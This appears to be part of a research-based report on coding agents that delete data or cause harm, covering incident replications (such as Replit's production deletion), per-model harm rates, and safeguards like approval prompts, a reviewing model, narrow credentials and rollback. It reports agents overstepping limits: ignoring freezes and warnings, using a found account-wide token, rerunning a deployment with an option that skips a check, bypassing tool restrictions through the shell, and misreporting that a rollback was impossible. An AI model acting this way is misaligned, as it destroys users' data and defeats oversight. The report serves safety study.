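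Because the researchers set the hazard themselves and change nothing else, other differences between projects cannot explain the result.

Before testing a model, they ran two scripts on the task, both with the hazard and without it. The reckless script had to cause harm only when the hazard was present, and the careful script had to cause no harm in either version. A model from a different company than the one that built the test also checked that normal work on the task would lead to the hazard. These checks rule out tests in which failure is impossible or the task itself causes the harm.

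Because the researchers designed the controls so that even reckless behaviour would do no damage, a low rate of harm in them is expected. Harm in the controls would point to a faulty test. The share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present shows how the models behave.

Current models wiped the Replit records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. All the deletions came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 66 of its sessions, and GPT-5.6-sol also caused no harm. The experiment shows that an ordinary check can delete data when the test database is shared, even during a freeze. It cannot establish that Replit's agent deleted the data by running tests, because the public record does not identify the command.

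### How often current models repeated the harm

The researchers built 108 such replications from 96 incidents, including attacks, and ran each of the five models three times in every version. The table shows the percentage of sessions with harm when the hazard was present. Some categories overlap.

| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
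|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19 | 33 | 31 | 18 | 25 |
| No attacker | 48 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29 | 43 | 44 | 32 | 43 |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 23 | 30 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

In the controls, each model caused harm in at most 1% of sessions overall. The models were about equally likely to act on a wrong target, but only three of them broke explicit rules. With eight to ten replications in these rows, small differences could be due to chance, but the difference between zero and 23 to 30% is large.

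The researchers put a hazard into every such session, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday work either. The harm rate per task is the probability that a task contains a hazard times the probability that the model then causes harm. If one task in 1,000 contained a hazard like these, a model that causes harm in 25% of such cases would do so in one task in 4,000. The replications estimate only the second probability, and only for a selection of publicly known hazards.

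According to the paper's abstract, the method reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications. The five models did so in only 57 of the 108, or 53%. The higher figure includes 23 replications in which only older or weaker models, such as the small Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced the harm, and 16 that worked after the researchers made changes, such as allowing more steps or restoring missing details of a product. No model reproduced the harm in the remaining 12. For seven of those, the reports describe the destructive command but give little detail about the session that led to it.

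GPT-5.6-luna avoided several of the best-known mistakes but made others every time. In 30 additional sessions per incident, it always ran a clean-up script that reached the user's home directory and always followed links during a deletion, much like the agent in the Windows incident described earlier. It never repeated Replit's deletion, and it never deleted and recreated a whole cloud environment, as Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly had. The wider results show little sign that familiarity with famous incidents explains this pattern. Given the opening of each replication, three models could name the right incident for only 12 of the 108. The models repeated 7 of these 12 and 48 of the other 96, so they did not repeat recognisable incidents less often.

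The researchers later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions with a hazard. That figure covers 63 replications and leaves out 30 in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 affected by a set-up error. On the same 63, the five earlier models caused harm in 15 to 35% of sessions. The newer model is clearly safer than the worst of these, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 18%, so it may be no better than the best. It avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made.

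### What changed the agents' choices

The controls show that the hazard is necessary for the harm, but not why an agent proceeds when a hazard is present. The agent may not have seen the hazard, may not have understood what it would lead to, or may have prioritized the task.

In the transcripts of the 164 harmful sessions described earlier, the agent never named the hazard before acting. In 64 of those sessions, it had already received output showing the hazard. In the other 100, it would have had to look for further evidence. The sessions came only from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a model may have detected a hazard without mentioning it.

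Wang and colleagues therefore reran the sessions with a short note added after every tool output. In the Replit case, the most detailed note stated that the tests drop the production database. They also used a neutral note of the same length to test whether extra text alone makes an agent more careful. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of harm among the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
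|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note | 83–98% |
| Note with the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| Note with the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm with the full note, at 1 of 40 sessions. When the note left out the consequence, the model caused harm in 58% of sessions. It often missed the link between a fact and its effect. An agent may read that the tests and the live site share a database and still not conclude that running the tests will delete live records. Repeating a ban on changes does not supply that link, since an agent can believe that running a test obeys the ban.

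The baseline is as high as 85 to 98% because the researchers tested each model only on the 7 to 11 replications where it caused harm most consistently, in at least two of its three original sessions. The full note might help more, or less, in cases where a model fails only occasionally. The last three changes ran on fewer replications because not every case has a rule or a safe method, so small differences between the rows mean little. The writer of such a note must already know about the hazard, so the experiment is better evidence about causes than about what would happen in an unfamiliar project.

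They also reran the harmful step from each of 208 sessions with one element changed, using the method from the previous section. A session can count in both middle rows.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 34 | 49 | 49 | 34 | 42 | 208 |
| Removing the request for the step, or pressure in the task, prevented harm | 15 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 17 | 63 |
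| A warning prevented harm whether it came early or late | 15 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 53 |
| Harm persisted despite every change | 2 | 22 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 42 |

At least one change prevented the harm in 118 sessions. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had not seen the hazard. The mistake began with the instruction if the user asked for the step, although the agent could still have checked what the step would do. If a warning was enough to prevent the harm, the agent would probably have acted differently had it known about the hazard, which is consistent with an honest error.

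The 42 sessions in the last row look different because the researchers had placed a warning in the last output before the decision, and the model took the harmful step anyway. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49. A false belief about the environment is a weak explanation for these cases. The model may have given the user's request more weight than the warning, or it may have failed to connect the two.

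The count of 42 is probably too high, however, because the test for a cause is strict. A change had to at least halve the harm, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals before and after. With five attempts on each side, only a fall from five harmful choices to none meets this condition. If a model chose the harmful step four times out of five without a warning and never with one, the intervals would still overlap, and the session would count as one in which the model ignored the warning. Some of the 34 sessions that fit none of the paper's categories may also have had a cause that five attempts could not reveal.

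In these experiments, agents acted as if a step were safe, but none of the experiments recorded how likely the agents would have said the step was to succeed. Nobody has yet measured whether an agent that reports lower confidence in such a case is more likely to stop.

### The model or its surroundings

People who discuss an incident often blame either the model or the system around it. Lemkin asked how anyone could use an agent in production if it ignores orders. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised changes to the platform. When news reports blamed Kiro for an outage of Amazon's cloud services, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Madden, writing for the makers of Prisma, likewise faulted the database tools.

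Al Hasan and Biswas put more weight on the model and attribute the severe failures to "systemic cognitive limits". They tried to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the harness, the software around it. In a sample of 15 issues, they assigned nine to the model and six to the harness. With so few cases, the model's share could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The sample also covered only the three most frequent contributing factors, and public issues seldom include the records needed to tell what the harness did.

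The rebuilt incidents allow a more systematic comparison because all five models faced the same cases. Differences between these replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the models explain 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task. All five models caused harm in 18 replications and none did in 51. In the other 39, some models caused harm and others did not.

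These percentages do not measure blame. Suppose two models face two cases, and both delete the data every time in one case and never in the other. All the variance is then between the cases. But if any careful developer would have avoided the deletion, both models would have the same serious fault. The study did not test people, so it cannot show whether they would have made the same mistakes.

The 2% also depends on which models were tested. All five were recent, although the cases varied widely, from deleted files to payments. Older and weaker models repeated the failure in 23 replications where none of the five did, so including them would probably have raised the model's share. The average also hides large differences between models on particular cases. In the Replit deletion, for example, GPT-5.6-luna was safe and other models were not.

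Part of the 75% may come from how the researchers built the tests. They had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the original versions. The overall rate of harm was similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old ones. But the old and new versions gave the same result on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. With three sessions per case, chance explains some of the disagreement. Even so, small details that a report leaves out can probably decide whether a model does harm. This supports the view that surroundings matter, but it also makes any single replication less reliable.

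Commercial products did better than the overall rates suggest. Of ten rebuilt cases of destructive actions, Codex CLI and Claude Code failed only in the iCloud case described earlier. Both passed the other nine, including the Replit deletion, where they stopped to ask for permission, and a `terraform destroy` with an old state file, as at DataTalks.Club. They also completed 22 and 20 of their 30 control tasks, so they did not avoid harm by doing nothing.

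However, each product had only three sessions per case, so the absence of harm in any one case is weak evidence of safety. It is also unclear how much the products' own instructions and tools helped. In the researchers' simpler harness, GPT-5.6-sol did exactly as well as in Codex CLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one more session than in Claude Code, when it wiped the Replit records. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in four of the ten cases in the same harness.

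In these ten cases, changing the model made more difference than changing the harness. The environment could still play a large role, because an accident can have several causes and removing any one of them may prevent it. In the Replit replication, a temporary test database protected the live records from every model, and GPT-5.6-luna left those records intact even when the tests used the live database.

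## Limiting the damage of a wrong plan

Better-calibrated confidence and reviews that search for bugs can help a user identify which plans to distrust, but they do little when both the agent and the reviewer are sure of a wrong plan. Other safeguards work even then, because they require checking the actual state of the system, leave the decision to someone else, or make the harmful action impossible or reversible.

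### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the user of the web shop writes "Delete the old test orders on staging", and the agent prepares this command:

```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-01-01'"
```

`psql` sends commands to a PostgreSQL database, and `DATABASE_URL` is a setting that holds the database's address and password. The command is right only if the address belongs to staging, all orders from before 2026 are test orders, nobody needs them, and deleting them affects nothing else. The table lists six steps that can prevent or limit the damage if one of these assumptions is false.

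| Step | False belief it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current state | "This server is staging" | Wrong orders on the right server |
| Print the exact objects | "Only old test orders match" | Objects outside the list, such as invoices that the database deletes along with the orders |
| Compare the list with the request | "This is what the user meant" | Mistakes that fit a vague request |
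| Ask for approval | "Nobody needs these orders", if the user knows better | Anything the user does not see, know or read |
| Use a credential that works only on staging | "This server is staging", even if nobody checked | Wrong deletions within staging |
| Keep a way back | Any of them, if someone notices in time | Effects outside the database, such as emails to customers |

The agent can check which database it is connected to by querying the database's name and address. The name may not help, since a staging database is often a copy with the same name. The agent therefore has to compare the address with a reliable record. It should do this right before the deletion and over the same connection. At DataTalks.Club, the state file changed partway through the task, so an earlier check would have been out of date.

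The agent prints the objects by running the same filter with `SELECT` in place of `DELETE`. Suppose this lists 214 orders, and 12 of them have real customers' email addresses because someone copied live data to staging. Those 12 do not fit the description "test orders", so the agent should leave them out or ask about them. It should then delete the other 202 by order number, because the filter may match different orders by the time the user approves. The agent can find the invoices by running the deletion inside a transaction, counting the rows in every table, and undoing the deletion with `ROLLBACK`.

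An agent that is confident it is on staging may skip the first three steps, so the harness or the service has to enforce them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a rule that gives the model reviewing commands the project's current Git status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. Similarly, Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows the differences before applying them, according to Abdelwahab.

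### An ideal approver

Wang and colleagues tested several safeguards in their rebuilt incidents. One was a simulated user who approved only actions the task had asked for. Another was a set of checks at the tool layer, outside the model, such as limited credentials, spending caps and lists of permitted actions. The table shows how many of the finished sessions were harmful.

| Model | Approval by a simulated user | Checks at the tool layer | Instructions, labels or a monitoring model |
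|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 27 | 7 of 144 | 2 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 of 27 | 5 of 144 | 10 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 27 | 5 of 144 | 11 of 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 27 | 3 of 144 | 0 of 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 27 | 6 of 154 | 3 of 42 |

The columns cover different cases, including attacks by outsiders, so the safeguards can't be ranked fairly by comparing them. With no harm in 27 sessions, the true rate of harm could be up to about 12%. Still, instructions and labels were clearly less reliable for Gemini and DeepSeek than for the other models, while the tool-layer checks worked about equally well for all five.

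The tool-layer checks did worse when the researchers rewrote cases so that the harmful action took a different form. Harm then occurred in 7 of 69 sessions with GPT-5.6-luna and 30 of 69 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rewritten cases imitate an attacker, but an agent without bad intentions may also try another method when one is blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that, after its deployment failed a check, tried again with an option that skips the check.

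The simulated user never tired and always knew what the task required, but it could still approve a harmful step if the task called for it. In the Replit replication, for example, running the tests is a normal way to check a repair, so an approver who did not know about the shared database would have little reason to refuse.

### Real approvers

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and gives the figure as 97% in its August 2026 post. If 97 of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a careful user will also approve 97, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

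An experiment in the later post is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which another model reviews the commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

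The testers had little to lose because the environment was not their own, and users may protect their own data more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product does better than its users. However, a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also suggests that approval is often superficial. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of seven types of action.

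In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action individually blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions than people who set rules in advance. The reported counts imply that about 60% of these actions were allowed in the group with rules and about 40% in the group without them.

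The rules helped little because 114 of the 140 that participants chose were "ask", which sent the decision back to them. Participants in this group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that got through. Unlike Anthropic, Yan did not find automated review safer than individual approval. Yan's sessions were much shorter, and the prompts described the actions in plain language, which may have helped people notice excessive actions.

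*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. In the web shop, such a prompt would contain the date filter and the word `DATABASE_URL`, but not the server's address or the 12 real customers. If the prompt showed the address and the list of orders, the user could check them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be because plans are easier to judge, though users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

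### A model that approves commands

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In this mode, the harness allows read-only tools, and it allows edits inside the project because version control makes them easy to review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a second model, which first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same information before deciding.

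When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the harness asks the user instead.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and withholds command outputs mainly because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block that deletion because the user had not named that job.

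Withholding outputs from the reviewer also hides useful evidence. If a query shows that the web shop's command is about to run on the live server, the reviewer doesn't see that result. It sees the user's request for a deletion on staging and a command containing `DATABASE_URL`, so it may have no reason to object. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the model lacks context about the environment.

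In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but has not authorised it to overwrite the branch's history.

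Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to production themselves.

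### Rules in a prompt and limits on access

A rule in a prompt is only part of the text the model uses to generate its next command, so the false belief behind a wrong plan can also lead the agent to break the rule. For example, an agent that mistakes the live server for staging can break a ban on live changes without noticing. If its credential worked only on staging, its login to the live server would fail whatever the agent believed.

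*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow the user's instructions. It ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when shortening a long session. A model that follows instructions more reliably could help with the first problem but not the second, because the instruction is no longer in its prompt.

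Filters that block commands by their text are stricter than a rule in a prompt, but blocking `rm` does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file with `os.remove`. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which filters failed because they checked the text of a command rather than its effect. In 77 reports, agents used the shell to get around restrictions on their built-in tools, for example by running `cat` to read a file that the file reader was blocked from opening. It is more reliable to enforce limits where the effect occurs, such as in the database or the cloud account.

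After Lemkin's incident, Replit restricted its agent's access to the production database. Its current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the database and can read it only through a copy. Protecting the live records from the agent's direct commands therefore no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction not to make changes during a freeze.

Even with the databases separated, an agent's mistake can reach live data when the user publishes an app, because Replit also applies changes in the development database's structure to production. If the agent removed a column from the development database because it wrongly believed the column was unused, publishing could delete the live column and its data. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets users test the app on a migrated copy of production. It applies the changes only after the user approves them, so the last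 protection is again an approver.

When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already offered credentials limited to a single project or environment. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required. Railway plans to revise this. It also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens. The user selects which projects the connection covers, and no token remains on the computer.

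Giving an agent a narrow credential does not help if it can also find a broader one. The PocketOS agent found an account-wide token in a file unrelated to its task, so giving it a separate staging token might not have prevented the deletion. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use.

### Keeping a way back

Railway's API now delays all deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and users can undo them. Railway also delays deleting backups, so a single request can no longer erase the data and its backups at once. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, and the user can ask its support team to restore it.

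Such a delay protects only against mistakes that someone notices in time. In the file reports that cover this, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest did not notice. Users also need to know that they can undo the damage. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore his database. His company, SaaStr, later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks.

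Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots and shows the agent which files each command has affected. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the agent's goal, so the agent left them in place. The original files were still intact, and the user could reject the changes at the end.

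This shows that an agent can correct a false belief about a command if it sees the command's effects. However, the tests are few and come from the system's designers. YoloFS covers only files, so a deletion request to Railway would still take effect.

Some coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. According to *ACRFence* (2026), this restores the local state but cannot undo actions on outside services, and it can cause new damage. If an agent transfers money and then returns to a checkpoint before the transfer, its restored state no longer records the transfer, so it may send the money again. Such actions can therefore be undone only if the outside service has a way to reverse them.

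*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for undoing effects on outside services were even rarer. When an effect can't be undone, as with a sent email or a leaked password, only steps taken before the action can limit the damage.

### What the limits cost

Strict limits can also prevent useful work. In the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a safeguard and 7 of 27 (26%) with the simulated approver. The difference could be due to chance with so few sessions, and the tasks were not all the same. But an approver who refuses every step the task does not clearly require will probably block some harmless ones.

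Sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections that a command can reach, have a similar drawback. Zhong and colleagues collected reports in which sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails this way, many harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and repeated offers can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, because every new capability needs its own settings.

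Users often remove protections that slow them down. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. On Replit's forum, a user in the thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation annoying during active development. One reply suggests connecting the live app to the development database. This would save work, but it would also let the agent change live data again, as it could in Lemkin's case.

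One way to limit the damage is to let agents make reversible changes freely and ask for approval only when an action could not be undone or would reach production. YoloFS takes a similar approach. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it completed 99%, as many as in an ordinary set-up, and interrupted the user less. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, though users might pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer. For the deletion in the web shop example, a credential that cannot reach the live database is therefore safer than relying on the user to notice the wrong address.
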